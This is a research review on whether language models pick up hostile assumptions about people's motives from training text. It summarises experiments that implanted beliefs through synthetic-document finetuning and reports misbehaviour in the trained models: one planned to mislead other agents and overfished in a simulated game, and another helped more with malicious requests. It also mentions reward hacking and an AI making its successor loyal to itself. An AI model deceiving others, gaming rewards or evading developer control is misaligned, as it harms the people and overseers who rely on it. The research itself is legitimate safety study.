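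A model's expectations about its own users may depend more on what people write about AI. Companies and journalists report on users who ran scams or spread propaganda with a chatbot, but rarely on users who made ordinary requests, such as asking for a recipe. A model that learned about AI users mainly from such reports could greatly overestimate how many of them are criminals. These reports can't be used to measure the overestimate, because they leave out the harmless users.

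### Why positive words can be common too

Other evidence suggests that human writing is fairly positive. Dodds and colleagues reported in 2015 that the words people use lean positive across languages. Robertson and colleagues classified 2.83 per cent of the words in Upworthy headlines as positive and 2.62 per cent as negative, even though negative words attracted clicks.

Language models don't seem to have learned general pessimism from this text either. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models to rate how it would feel to win or lose various sums, on a scale from −50 to +50. When rating each sum separately, eight of nine assistants gave stronger ratings to gains than to equal losses, whereas people in a similar experiment had rated the two about equally. A base version of Llama 3.1 405B showed the same pattern, rating a £5 win at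 about +41 and a £5 loss at about −32. Marks and Vollberg call the base-model result preliminary, but it suggests that post-training isn't the only source of the models' optimism. However, it concerns feelings about money, not other people's intentions.

Text can over-represent both positive words and hostile motives, because a word count covers all text, while the share of hostile motives covers only passages in which someone causes harm. In a hypothetical collection of 1,000 passages, 950 describe holidays, recipes and football matches, and 50 describe one person harming another. Positive words could easily outnumber negative ones. But if 30 of the 50 harms are deliberate, when only 5 in 50 would be in real life, the collection over-represents hostile motives by a factor of six.

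Positive words can also describe a hostile act. "She smiled sweetly and told everyone my secret" strongly suggests malice despite its two positive words, while "I'm so sorry, I feel awful, I completely forgot" suggests none, even though its words are mostly negative.

For the same reason, the large share of text that mentions no motive doesn't help much. Computer code, bus timetables and washing-machine manuals make hostile motives rarer in the collection as a whole, but a model continuing a story about a missed lunch probably relies on what it learned from similar stories.

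### Retelling a story again and again

Researchers can also look for a model's leanings with a transmission chain, in which the model rewrites a text, a fresh copy of the model rewrites the result, and so on. Leanings too small to notice in one retelling can add up over many. If each retelling had a 2 per cent chance of turning an unexplained bump into a deliberate push, and no retelling ever turned it back, 64 per cent of chains would contain a push after 50 steps.

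Acerbi and Stubbersfield ran such chains in 2023. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) reports that models in their study often favoured negative over positive information, as people do, both in what they kept and in what they added.

Perez and colleagues found no general drift towards hostility. They had six models rephrase, take inspiration from or continue 20 texts over 50 steps. Rude and disrespectful language quickly fell to almost nothing. Rephrasing largely preserved how positive the texts were, and the two freer tasks produced more positive texts than rephrasing did.

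Post-training doesn't seem to explain the politeness. Perez and colleagues compared two of the models with their base versions and found that the chains ended at similar levels of rudeness and positivity. They suggest that developers had removed much of the toxic text before pretraining. If so, counts from the open web may overstate the hostility in pretraining data.

*Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) used longer chains and a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash. In one experiment, the model passed on posts about leaving a job, each written to express one emotion. Each post went through 100 chains of 100 steps. At the end of each chain, the model rewrote the text for a human reader, and another model judged which emotion was strongest. The table shows how often that was still the original emotion.

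| Original emotion | After 100 steps | After rewriting for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 96% | 27% |
| Anger | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 4% | 1% |

The angry post is the most relevant here because its writer felt betrayed and wanted revenge. Its anger nearly always survived the chain in a milder form, but often disappeared when the model addressed a person. The post expressing disgust contained moral condemnation, but after 100 steps it mostly read as hopeful (61 per cent) or anxious (33 per cent). The model therefore tended to soften hostile feelings. It is unclear whether it also dropped the accusations behind them, because the judge rated emotions, not claims about motives.

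One very excited post about the new job, whose writer was both "thrilled" and "terrified", did turn negative, falling from 5.9 to 3.0 on a scale where 4 is neutral. Ghafouri and Ferrara think the model may have kept the signs of strong emotion but lost the happy context. This shows that a message with mixed emotions can become negative, but this case involved no judgement of another person.

In another experiment, the model retold a news article about a library renovation. About nine of its 26 details survived, and expressions of doubt were among those that disappeared quickly. Losing them could turn a suspicion about someone's motives into an accusation. For example, the model might drop only "may have" from "She may have left my name off on purpose", although it could just as well drop the whole suspicion.

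Neither of these two later studies included an act with an unclear motive, so they don't show whether ambiguous details turn hostile. A researcher could easily test this by sending the story of the child bumped into a puddle through 100 chains and counting how many final versions describe an accident, a deliberate push, or leave the question open. If the hostile versions outnumbered the accidental ones, the bias would come from the model, since the original story favours neither reading.

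### How to count hostile motives in text

A direct test of the premise would compare motives in writing with motives in life. None of the studies above did this, although the study of deaths and news coverage made a similar comparison for causes of death.

The researcher would first draw a random sample of passages in which one person harms another, from a missed lunch to a stabbing. OLMo's training text would be a good source because it is public and a model has learned from it. Searching for words such as "attacked" would miss most accidents, so a language model might have to find the passages. People should check its choices, in case it overlooks harms that nobody intended.

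Two people would then code the motive in each passage as a wish to harm, selfishness, carelessness, accident, good intentions or none stated. They should record only stated motives, not ones they suspect, or their own hostile attribution bias would affect the count.

Comparing written portrayals of motives with real life is harder. Volunteers could keep a diary of every time someone hurt, insulted or inconvenienced them, but they would forget small bumps and might misjudge people's reasons. Reminders at random times would help them remember. Researchers could also film a playground or an office and afterwards ask both people involved in each incident what had happened, although someone who meant harm may not admit it.

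Suppose the researcher collects 2,000 passages, of which 800 state a motive, and 1,000 incidents from diaries. All the numbers here are invented.

| Harm | Diary incidents | Hostile | Passages that state a motive | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 900 | 45 (5%) | 200 | 20 (10%) |
| Serious | 100 | 35 (35%) | 600 | 480 (80%) |
| All | 1,000 | 80 (8%) | 800 | 500 (62.5%) |

Hostile motives are nearly eight times as common in the passages as in the diaries (62.5 against 8 per cent). This is partly because people write more about serious harm, which is more often deliberate. If the writers had reported motives accurately within each row, 10 of the minor harms and 210 of the serious ones would be hostile, or 27.5 per cent of the total. The rest of the difference is because writers also favour hostile cases among harms of the same seriousness.

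For ambiguous vignettes, the first row matters most. A model that learned from these passages would assign minor slights a 10 per cent chance of being malicious, which is twice the true rate of 5 per cent but far below 62.5 per cent. The model should still rate forgetting as the probable reason the friend missed lunch. The premise could therefore be true of writing in general and still have little effect on the everyday cases that assistants discuss.

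If the 1,200 passages without a stated motive all describe innocent acts, the overall hostile share falls from 62.5 to 25 per cent; if they all describe hostile acts, it rises to 85 per cent. Readers usually infer the motive in such passages, and a model may do so too. The researcher should therefore report the results with and without these passages, and check how many make the motive obvious without stating it.

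The same figures would help to test the second premise, that pretraining passes the distortion on. A base model that assigns a 10 per cent chance to malice behind a minor slight matches the passages, while one that assigns 5 per cent has somehow corrected for them. A match alone would not prove that the passages caused the model's estimate. To show that, researchers have to vary the training text, as they do in experiments that train models on chosen documents.

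## Whether descriptions of people change how a model reads them

Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) tested in *Social Priors* whether text can change what a model expects of people. They trained copies of one model on documents that gave people who use AI different motives. The copy trained on stories of exploitative users then attributed bad intent to most harmless requests.

### The same tasks with four different motives

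Synthetic-document finetuning starts with a claim, such as "most people use AI assistants to exploit others." Researchers have a language model write thousands of documents that assert the claim or take it for granted, then train another model on them as in pretraining. This second model sees no example conversations with users during the training, so any change in how it treats users comes from the descriptions alone.

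Descriptions can also affect behaviour in other areas, such as reward hacking, which means earning a high score by a trick instead of doing the task properly. In preliminary work, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that training a model on documents that discussed such tricks without demonstrating them could make it use them more or less often.

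Kumar and colleagues began with 1,625 scenarios based on usage reports from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each scenario combines a field, a role and a task, such as a product manager who uses an assistant to draft a strategy document. Google's Gemma 4 31B outlined each document, leaving a gap for the person's motive, and then wrote four versions with the same names, genre and approximate length. This is how four versions of one news article explain the product manager's request:

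| Set of documents | The product manager's motive |
|---|---|
| Helping | To make the product usable for people with severe motor impairments |
| Ambition | To improve the manager's own standing and win over the leadership |
| Task | To finish a document that the project requires |
| Exploitation | To deceive executives and get an undeserved budget increase |

Every document also reported, or treated as common knowledge, that the motive it described was the usual one among AI users. Each set had 12,358 training documents.

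Kumar and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on each set. They ran the training three times per set with different random seeds, because chance affects what a model learns. They repeated the experiment with OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct. Both models had already been trained as assistants.

The training changed what the models said about users. The exploitation model chose the exploitative description of users in 98 per cent of its answers, compared with 7 per cent for the original Qwen. Its trust score for people in general also fell, from 4.0 to 1.7 on a scale from 1 to 5, and its score for AI users was 1.0, the lowest possible.

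Such answers don't prove that a model believes what it was trained on. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, found that the method often but not always implants genuine beliefs. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that a model may be playing a role or hold the belief only in some contexts.

Kumar and colleagues therefore told the models that their recent training had contained something false and asked what they really thought. The models' estimates of users' motives still differed depending on which documents they had been trained on. The researchers also tested the trained models with a probe that separated true from false statements about cities and Spanish translations in the original Qwen. Each model represented the claims in its own documents as truer than the competing claims. These results make it less likely that the models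 were only reciting their documents, although a model could also keep playing a role in both tests.

### Bad intent behind harmless requests

Kumar and colleagues used 300 of the 700 tasks they counted in OpenSafeIntent to test how the models judged individual users. Each task was worded as a benign, a dual-use and a malicious request. The models had to label the user's intent positive, neutral or negative, and the researchers recorded the probability each model gave to "negative".

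For the exploitation model, this probability averaged 78 per cent on benign requests and 99 per cent on dual-use ones. For the original Qwen and the other three trained models, it was at most 2 per cent on benign requests and 23 per cent on dual-use ones. On malicious requests it was at least 87 per cent for all the models, so the exploitation model had mostly stopped distinguishing between good and bad intent, rather than become better at spotting bad intent.

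The models also described users in their own words. In one example, a user could get their husband a large discount on a car repair but didn't feel like going to the dealership, and had already done a lot for him that year. The original Qwen described someone who felt unappreciated and wanted balance in the relationship, while the exploitation model described someone who wanted to punish the husband by making him pay more. Across 300 requests for advice, words for manipulation, deception, coercion or gaining an advantage over others appeared in 36 per cent of the exploitation model's descriptions and no more than 8 per cent of any other model's.

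These tests resemble the training documents, which contained thousands of cases where an ordinary request had an exploitative purpose, so part of the effect may be a formula that the model repeats. During a simulated fishing game, two agents running on the exploitation model suddenly wrote that a user's request for a summary was only a "surface-level task" and that the real aim was to discredit a colleague, although the game had no such user.

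### How the exploitation model treated a user's history

In some runs, Kumar and colleagues put five earlier requests from the same fictional user before the new request. These histories came in matched versions. For example, a college instructor asks for a lesson outline either to help students with different levels of preparation or to give one class an edge over others.

On dual-use requests, the probability of negative intent was 26 to 29 percentage points higher with an exploitative history than with a helpful one in the helping, ambition and task models. The difference was 9 points in the original Qwen and zero in the exploitation model.

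That zero difference is weaker evidence that the model ignores people's histories than it seems, because the model already gave bad intent a probability of 99 per cent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an exploitative history multiplies the odds of bad intent by 2.5 and a helpful history divides them by 2.5. A model that starts at 20 per cent would move to 38 per cent with the exploitative history and 9 per cent with the helpful one, a difference of 29 points. A model that starts at 99 per cent and gives the histories the same weight would move to 99.6 and 97.5 per cent, a difference of 2 points.

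Another of their tests is more convincing. Given only a user's history, the original Qwen put the probability of negative intent at 78 per cent if the history was exploitative and near zero if it was helpful. The exploitation model's figure stayed between 85 and 95 per cent regardless of the history. It seems to have a hostile prior and to tend to ignore evidence against it. The documents may have taught it to do this, since in them, requests that looked innocent repeatedly turned out to be exploitative.

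### Suspicion without caution

An assistant might refuse more requests if it suspects its users. To test this, Kumar and colleagues had the models choose between helping directly (scored 1), giving limited help (0.6), asking a question (0.3) and refusing (0).

| Model | Benign requests | Malicious requests |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| Exploitation model | 0.79 | 0.27 |

The exploitation model was only slightly less willing than the original to help with benign requests, even though it attributed most of them to people with bad intentions. It was much more willing to help with malicious requests. It also gave more help with malicious requests to users who looked worse, scoring 0.24 higher after an exploitative history than after a helpful one.

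These scores come from the probabilities of four answer letters, not from what the model wrote when it helped. A score of 0.27 doesn't mean that the model helped 27 per cent of the time, because a model that always asked a question would score 0.3.

One possible explanation comes from the refusal rule in the section on bias, under which a decision to refuse depends on both the possible harm and the chance of bad intent. The training raised the model's estimate of that chance, but it may also have made the model care less about the harm. On a questionnaire with 1,000 items per trait, the exploitation model chose the answers typical of psychopathy 96 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the original. Another model rated the exploitation model's answers to eight open questions 23 out of 100 for alignment, compared with 84 for the original's.

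So the documents made the model judge users more harshly and also more likely to behave like the people they described. The experiment is therefore harder to interpret, because some of the behaviour that looks like distrust may come from a change in the model's own character.

### Distrust of people, but not of random devices

In the trust games, a model started with $10 and decided how much to send to another player. The game tripled the money, and the other player could return some of it. In most versions, the model first saw a record of what the player had returned to others. In some versions, a random device with the same record decided how much to return, and the other participant kept the rest. The table shows how many dollars the models sent after ten past exchanges.

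| Who decides the return | Past returns | Original Qwen | Helping model | Exploitation model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Generous | 6.2 | 8.6 | 7.3 |
| An AI user | Generous | 6.0 | 8.6 | 3.7 |
| A random device | Generous | 5.1 | 8.9 | 9.0 |
| A person | Exploitative | 3.9 | 4.3 | 0.08 |
| A random device | Exploitative | 3.6 | 5.4 | 7.2 |

In the last column, the exploitation model sent $0.08 to a person with an exploitative record and $7.19 to a device with the same record. Sending $0.08 is sensible for anyone who wants to keep their money, because this person has cheated ten partners, so the $7.19 is the odd result. The two amounts show that the model's distrust depends on whether a person is in control, but not that it was too suspicious of this person.

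The second row is better evidence of bias. The exploitation model sent an AI user only half as much as it sent a person with the same generous record. Low expectations don't explain the amount here either, since the exploitation and helping models both expected about $15 back if they sent the full $10.

Without any record, the exploitation model predicted a smaller return from a stranger than the original Qwen did ($9.73 against $11.30), but it sent more ($3.47 against $1.54). The amount a model sends is therefore a poor measure of how it judges the other player.

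Kumar and colleagues also had five agents share a lake with 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents chose their catches, and the remaining fish then doubled, up to 100 tons. If each agent took 10 tons a month, they could fish forever. Groups of five original Qwen agents lasted the full 12 months in all five runs. When the exploitation model replaced one agent, the groups lasted 3.7 months on average, and none of the 15 reached 12 months. When the helping model replaced one agent instead, 14 of 15 groups lasted 12 months.

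The exploitation model took an average of 23 tons in the first month, and in every run its private notes for that month included a plan to mislead the others. In one run, it justified this by assuming that the others were using "similar strategies of deception and coercion", although none had yet done anything. This is a hostile attribution followed by an aggressive act, as in Dodge's research on children. But the attribution may have been an excuse rather than a cause, because a model that had become exploitative might have overfished anyway.

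### Did the claim about users cause the change?

The exploitation documents had several features that could have led the model to read people suspiciously. They were negative in tone and described AI systems that helped people do harm, and in the main experiment they were the only thing the model trained on. Kumar and colleagues tested these possibilities with other sets of documents.

Gloomy text alone did not produce the suspicion. Kumar and colleagues tested this by training a model on accounts of misfortunes that were nobody's fault, such as a late frost that killed every bud in a vineyard. The model assigned negative intent a probability near zero on benign requests and 13 per cent on dual-use ones, much like the original Qwen. It described users as manipulative in only 4 per cent of cases. They trained it only once on Qwen, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

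But the misfortune documents contain no wrongdoing, so they don't show whether the text had to be about AI users. A set of documents about people who exploit each other without AI would have tested this, and would have been closer to the inheritance argument, which concerns writing about people in general.

As another control, Kumar and colleagues trained Qwen on documents about misbehaving AI from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). Qwen then agreed only 8 per cent of the time that users are exploitative, and its trust in people fell only from 4.0 to 3.7. But its alignment rating also stayed about the same, so the documents had not made it behave badly in that test. The control therefore can't rule out that a change in the exploitation model's own character contributed to its suspicion.

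The researchers then generated the exploitation documents again, with instructions and a filter to remove descriptions of how assistants behave. The new model endorsed the exploitative claim every time and gave AI users the lowest trust score. The filter missed some passages, including one about an AI system built for a world of manipulation, but the result suggests that descriptions of users can produce most of the effect. The new model's distrust was less consistent in the trust games, where it sent $7.25 to an AI user with a generous record, about twice as much as the first exploitation model sent. Its character was still bad, with an alignment rating of 30 out of 100.

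In another test, Kumar and colleagues limited how far the models' activations could move from those of an ordinary assistant. The exploitation model still endorsed its documents' claims and still sent less money than the helping model. This is some evidence that the beliefs don't depend on a change of character, although the researchers acknowledge that the limit may not undo the whole change.

Finally, they mixed the exploitation documents with ordinary web text. When the documents made up 1 per cent of the training tokens, the model endorsed the exploitative claim 64 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent after training on web text alone. That 1 per cent came from only about 130 different documents, each used about three times.

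The dose test measured only beliefs and money sent, so we don't know whether 130 documents would also make a model suspicious of benign requests. The reported figures for the models trained on misbehaving AI and on the filtered documents cover beliefs, traits and games, but not individual requests.

### Where OLMo differed

OLMo also learned the claims in its documents. After training on documents about exploitative users, it used words for manipulation and similar behaviour in 40 per cent of its descriptions of users, compared with at most 7 per cent for the original OLMo and the other trained versions. But Kumar and colleagues give no OpenSafeIntent results for OLMo, so the figures of 78 and 99 per cent come from one model, Qwen.

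The results from the games were less clear. OLMo's exploitation model sent an unfamiliar person $1.1, while its helping model sent $3.4, even though the exploitation model expected slightly more back ($13.2 against $12.6). Like Qwen's exploitation model, it sent more to a device ($3.5) than to a person with the same exploitative record ($1.5), but the difference was smaller than Qwen's.

In the fishing game, groups made up only of OLMo helping models failed in all 15 runs, and the original OLMo lasted 12 months in only three of five runs. A single exploitation model still did more damage than a single helping model. No group with one exploitation model lasted 12 months, compared with 7 of 15 groups with one helping model.

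### Why this doesn't show where real models' expectations come from

The experiment partly supports the second premise of the inheritance argument. It shows that, at least for Qwen, reading stories about bad people can change how a model judges its own users.

Whether ordinary pretraining has made models suspicious is a separate question, and there is reason to doubt it. The documents in each set all agreed with each other. When Gemma judged them without knowing which set they came from, it identified the intended motive almost every time. *Believe It or Not* reports that this kind of training works when documents are consistent with each other and repeat the claim clearly, and that realism matters much less. Ordinary writing is far less consistent. For example, someone may complain online that a friend skipped lunch out of spite, and three people reply that she probably forgot. Pretraining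 on such writing may therefore not have the same effect.

Even when the exploitation documents made up only 1 per cent of the mixture, there may have been little other text in it about why people use AI, because random web pages rarely discuss the subject. The mixture was also small, so 1 per cent of it was about 400,000 tokens, compared with 74 billion for 1 per cent of the OLMo training text from the last section.

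The timing also differed from real development, in which a model reads about people first and becomes an assistant later. Qwen and OLMo were already assistants when they read these documents. They received no general assistant training afterward, though Kumar and colleagues briefly trained the Qwen models to use tools before the fishing game. Text may have a stronger effect when it is the last thing a model learns from.

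The documents also stated their conclusion explicitly, reporting that researchers had analysed how people use AI and found that most of them exploit others. In reporting bias, any false generalisation is left to the reader. A newspaper that covers murders and ignores uneventful evenings never claims that most people are murderers, and a reader would conclude this only by treating the stories as a fair sample. The experiment shows that a model can learn from a stated false generalisation, but it doesn't show whether a model would draw one itself from a skewed set of stories.

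The original models are better evidence of what ordinary training has done, and they show little sign of the problem. Before Qwen was given the documents, it assigned a probability of about 5 per cent to exploitation being the main purpose of AI use. In an exploratory survey by Kumar and colleagues, five leading models all attributed the largest share of AI use to people pursuing their own legitimate goals. But these models had been through post-training, which could have removed or hidden a hostile prior.

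Kumar and colleagues also tested a copy of OLMo saved at the end of pretraining, after giving it some chat training so that it could answer questions. Its answers described most people as simply wanting to complete a task. This counts against the idea that pretraining gives models a strong expectation of hostile motives, but the comparison was exploratory, and the chat training may have affected the result.

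### Pretraining on different text

The most direct test would be to pretrain two models that differ only in their training text, one on an ordinary collection and the other on the same collection with fewer descriptions of hostile motives. If the second model read ambiguous vignettes more charitably, the difference would come from the text.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, considered this kind of experiment too expensive for their study of cognitive biases, such as letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate. They instead took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and trained separate versions of each on the two models' instruction data, the example tasks and answers used in post-training. Across 32 biases, models that shared their pretraining were more similar than models that shared their instruction data. This suggests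 that such biases mainly come from pretraining, but OLMo and T5 also differ in design, so the result can't be attributed to the text alone.

Researchers can afford to test the effect of training text directly in small models. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models with about a billion parameters each, which other researchers had pretrained on different mixtures of text. They measured stereotypes by comparing the probabilities a model assigned to two sentences, such as one calling Italians lazy and one calling them diligent.

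The models had broadly similar stereotypes despite being trained on different text. Leaving out Reddit brought gender stereotypes closer to neutral on both tests, but it moved racial stereotypes one way on one test and the opposite way on the other. Removing a source that seems hostile may therefore do little, perhaps because other sources contain the same associations. A researcher could give the same 25 models ambiguous stories, although models this small may not understand the stories well enough.

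Filtering may also work better for facts than for tendencies. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that removing text about biological threats kept knowledge of them out of models, even when someone later tried to train it back in. Filtering doesn't seem to have the same lasting effect on toxicity or on willingness to go along with harmful requests. Hostile attribution may be more like these tendencies. A model also needs some examples of malice to recognise it, so a filter that removed them all could make the model naive.

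### Testing a model as it learns

Researchers can also test checkpoints from different points in training to see when a bias appears. Yahia and colleagues did this for stereotypes with more than 780 checkpoints. In a small OLMo model, the bias rose most steeply in the first 7 per cent of pretraining, then stayed fairly stable. Early in training, the model also began to prefer the stereotyped sentences whose words most often appeared together in its training text. This is good evidence that the text shaped the stereotypes, although the researchers did not test whether removing those word pairs from the text would make the stereotypes disappear.

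Models seem to learn about morality early too. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) examined 37 early checkpoints of the same small OLMo model. The relations between the model's representations of moral concepts took shape within 2,000 to 5,000 training steps, while its accuracy kept improving afterwards. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) compared base models with their assistant versions and also traced the structure of their moral concepts to pretraining.

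None of this research tested hostile attribution, which may develop differently. A model can learn a stereotype from two words that often occur together, such as a nationality and "lazy". To judge why Priya left Dan's name off a report, it has to understand the situation and weigh several explanations, so a hostile bias might appear only later in training.

Yahia and colleagues also found that many early checkpoints could not give a valid answer to a multiple-choice question, even after five examples. A researcher could instead compare the probabilities a checkpoint assigns to "She left his name off on purpose" and "She left his name off by accident". One phrase may be more common in general, so the comparison should include the clearly accidental and clearly intentional versions of the story. It should also cover several training runs, because Yahia and colleagues found that stereotypes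 about physical appearance varied by 19 percentage points between models that differed only in their random seed.

### Tracing a judgement back to its sources

If a model judges that Priya acted out of spite, a researcher could ask which training documents led to that judgment. Data attribution methods estimate how a model's answer would change if a document had been left out of the training text. Their reliability is uncertain. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that earlier comparisons disagree, with simple keyword search beating more sophisticated methods on some tests and losing on others.

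The closest study concerns emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) identified patterns of activity that contribute to this misbehaviour in four models, and searched a million documents for those that activated the patterns most. It then examined whether training on these documents can cause the misbehaviour. The models' pretraining text was not public, so the researchers searched similar text.

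A researcher could search OLMo's actual training text for documents that strongly activate whatever the model uses to represent malice, then retrain a small model without them. The retraining is essential because a document can activate a representation without having created it. For example, a courtroom thriller might strongly activate a model's representation of malice even if the model had learned that representation from news reports.

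### A cheaper experiment

Adding documents after pretraining but before the model is trained as an assistant would take less compute. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) did this with documents about the rules a model should follow. Models trained on documents about different rules ended up with different values, even though their later alignment training was identical.

The same approach could test reporting bias if the documents were stories that drew no conclusions, including about how common malice is. A researcher could train three copies of a base model on the same 10,000 stories in which someone suffers a minor harm, with 5 per cent of the harms deliberate for the first copy, 25 per cent for the second and 60 per cent for the third. The researcher would then give all three the same assistant training and test them on new ambiguous stories and ordinary requests.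 The researcher should also test them before the assistant training, because if the copies differed before it but not after, the text would have taught them a bias that post-training removed or hid.

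## What post-training does to attributions learned from text

The third premise of the inheritance argument is that post-training leaves a hostile prior in place. In the whistleblower studies, assistants were more charitable than people, but they could have become so in at least three ways.

Post-training may erase a hostile prior, so that the assistant no longer expects bad motives. It may instead hide the prior, so that the assistant still represents malice but doesn't report it. Or the base model may never have been very hostile, and post-training may only have added a charitable manner. The table shows what each account predicts for an ambiguous story, such as the one in which Priya leaves Dan's name off their report.

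| Post-training | Base model | Assistant's ratings | Assistant's activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erases a hostile prior | Sees malice too often | Little malice | Little malice |
| Hides a hostile prior | Sees malice too often | Little malice | More malice than the ratings show |
| Adds a charitable manner | Sees little malice | Little malice, much virtue | Little malice, less virtue than the ratings show |

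The probe results for Gemma count against a large hidden prior, and its inflated ratings of virtue seem to reflect a charitable way of responding. But neither finding rules out that post-training erased an earlier prior, because that depends on what the model expected before post-training.

### How much of pretraining survives

One way to test whether post-training erases what models learned from text is to change the pretraining text and see how much of the effect remains in the finished assistants. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues did this by adding generated documents to the training text of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The documents described AI systems behaving badly or well in high-stakes situations. Some models received them throughout pretraining, at about 1 per cent of the text. Others received them only in midtraining (roughly the last tenth of the training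 text) or in a short extra stage at the end.

All the models then had the same post-training, first on example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows how often they chose the bad action when asked what an AI should do, for example whether an AI should make its successor loyal to the AI instead of to its developers.

| Documents added | Base model | After post-training |
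|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 41.0% |
| None, and most text about AI removed | 30.9% | 31.4% |
| Bad AI, throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% |
| Bad AI, midtraining only | 67.2% | 46.8% |
| Bad AI, at the very end | 73.5% | 47.5% |
| Good AI, throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% |
| Good AI, midtraining only | 6.0% | 20.2% |
| Good AI, at the very end | 0.9% | 14.4% |

Post-training cut the range between models by about half, from 73 percentage points among the base models to 35 among the finished assistants. It improved the worst models but made the best ones worse by 3 to 14 points.

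Models that received the bad documents late stayed 6 to 7 points above the model with no added documents, or up to 11 points above it with other instructions. But the model that received about ten times as many, spread throughout pretraining, ended up 14 points below the model with none. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. Hostile portrayals of people are also spread throughout ordinary training text, so post-training may remove their effects fairly easily if the same is true of them. However, the researchers trained each model only once, so chance could explain some of the differences.

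They also gave the models a questionnaire on three "dark" personality traits: Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. In one question, a user asks whether it is okay to destroy Fatme's business as payback, and the possible replies include talking to Fatme and spreading rumours. Among the base models, those trained on text about good AI scored lower on Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Post-training removed most of the differences in these traits, and those that remained in psychopathy were inconclusive.

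These documents described AI, and the test questions were about how an AI should behave, so the experiment provides little direct evidence about how models judge people. Its post-training also left out reinforcement learning, which many developers now use to reward good answers. Kumar and colleagues used text about people, but they gave their models no general assistant training afterwards. No study seems to have changed how the training text portrays people and then trained the models to be assistants.

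*Aligning to What?* (2025) offers some evidence that post-training does not erase attributions learned from text. It reports that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences between answers, did not meaningfully change the covert biases that models had after pretraining.

### What stays inside the assistant

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations linked to a trait. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo 3, a seven-billion-parameter model. To find the vector for evil, they had the model continue texts about a man called Alex, who wanted to cause harm in some versions and was harmless in others. The vector is the difference in the model's average activations between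 the two versions. They then added it to the activations while the model answered ordinary questions, and another model scored how evil the answers were.

Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of pretraining. The earliest ones had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the final ones, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Vectors from early checkpoints still made the finished assistant's answers more evil. Post-training weakened the effect of the evil and sycophantic vectors, mainly when the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers. The results were less consistent in a second model, Apertus, where most of the earlier vectors for evil had almost no effect on the finished assistant.

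These vectors don't show that a hostile prior survives post-training. A model needs some representation of malice to understand a crime novel, just as a trusting person still knows what spite is. Hostile attribution depends on how readily the model applies that representation when the evidence is unclear. The vectors also concern the conduct of the model or a character it plays, not its opinion of people.

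Tam makes the stronger claim that, in politics, post-training leaves a model's partisan structure intact but cuts its influence on the output. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B continued the words "Medicare for All would" with a prediction of disaster, while the post-trained assistant described the policy neutrally. Tam also found five patterns of activity linked to partisan arguments, such as attacks on Joe Biden. Some were active in the base model, but none were active in the assistant on any of the 84 prompts. When Tam added the anti-Biden pattern to both models, the base model called government diversity programmes "a joke", but the assistant still described them neutrally.

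This is weaker evidence of a hidden opinion than it seems. If the assistant were hiding partisan views, the patterns should have been active without showing in its answers, but they were inactive. Tam points out that adding a pattern shifted both models' partisan scores equally, but this follows from how the score is calculated. The assistant may have kept a capacity it doesn't use by default. Gemma's handling of malice looks similar, since it rarely mentioned spite until the story included a grudge.

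Undoing part of post-training would be a more direct test. In *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) removed the direction that leads to refusals from the activations of three small assistants, then asked the models to rate, from 0 to 10, how far various things have minds. Ratings rose by more than 2 points for chatbots, other technology and natural things such as the ocean, by 1.6 for animals, and by only 0.7 for people, a change of borderline significance. The models remained about as good at working out what others believe. Safety training therefore seems to have lowered these models' ratings of non-human minds, with much less effect on their ratings of people.

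Kim and colleagues didn't ask about motives, but a researcher could give ambiguous stories to the same altered models. If post-training had hidden a hostile prior, the models' ratings of malice might rise for ambiguous stories while staying low for clear accidents. If ratings rose for both, the alteration might just have made the models give higher ratings in general.

### Comparing base models with assistants

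In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi planned to compare Gemma with its base model, but they could conclude little from the comparison because the base model used only a narrow part of the rating scale.

Their probes also worked less well on the base model. The malice probe passed the researchers' checks in only two of the base model's layers, compared with seven of the assistant's, and the probes for self-interest and concern for others passed in none. In those two layers, the probe's reading of malice in Dr Bauer was between −0.40 and −0.31, lower than for texts in which people act from duty. This suggests that the base model was not hostile to begin with, as the third account predicts. But two layers and one story about exposing fraud are too little evidence to settle the question.

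*Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) compared Llama, Mistral and Gemma models before and after post-training, and found a difference in how they judge intent that none of the three accounts predicts. The models read about people who knowingly caused a side effect they didn't care about, and rated how intentional it was from 0 to 10. In one story, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline although he knows it will kill babies. People tend to call a side effect intentional when it is harmful but not when it is good, which philosophers call the Knobe effect. The base models rated harmful and good side effects as about equally intentional, while the post-trained models rated the harmful ones as more intentional.

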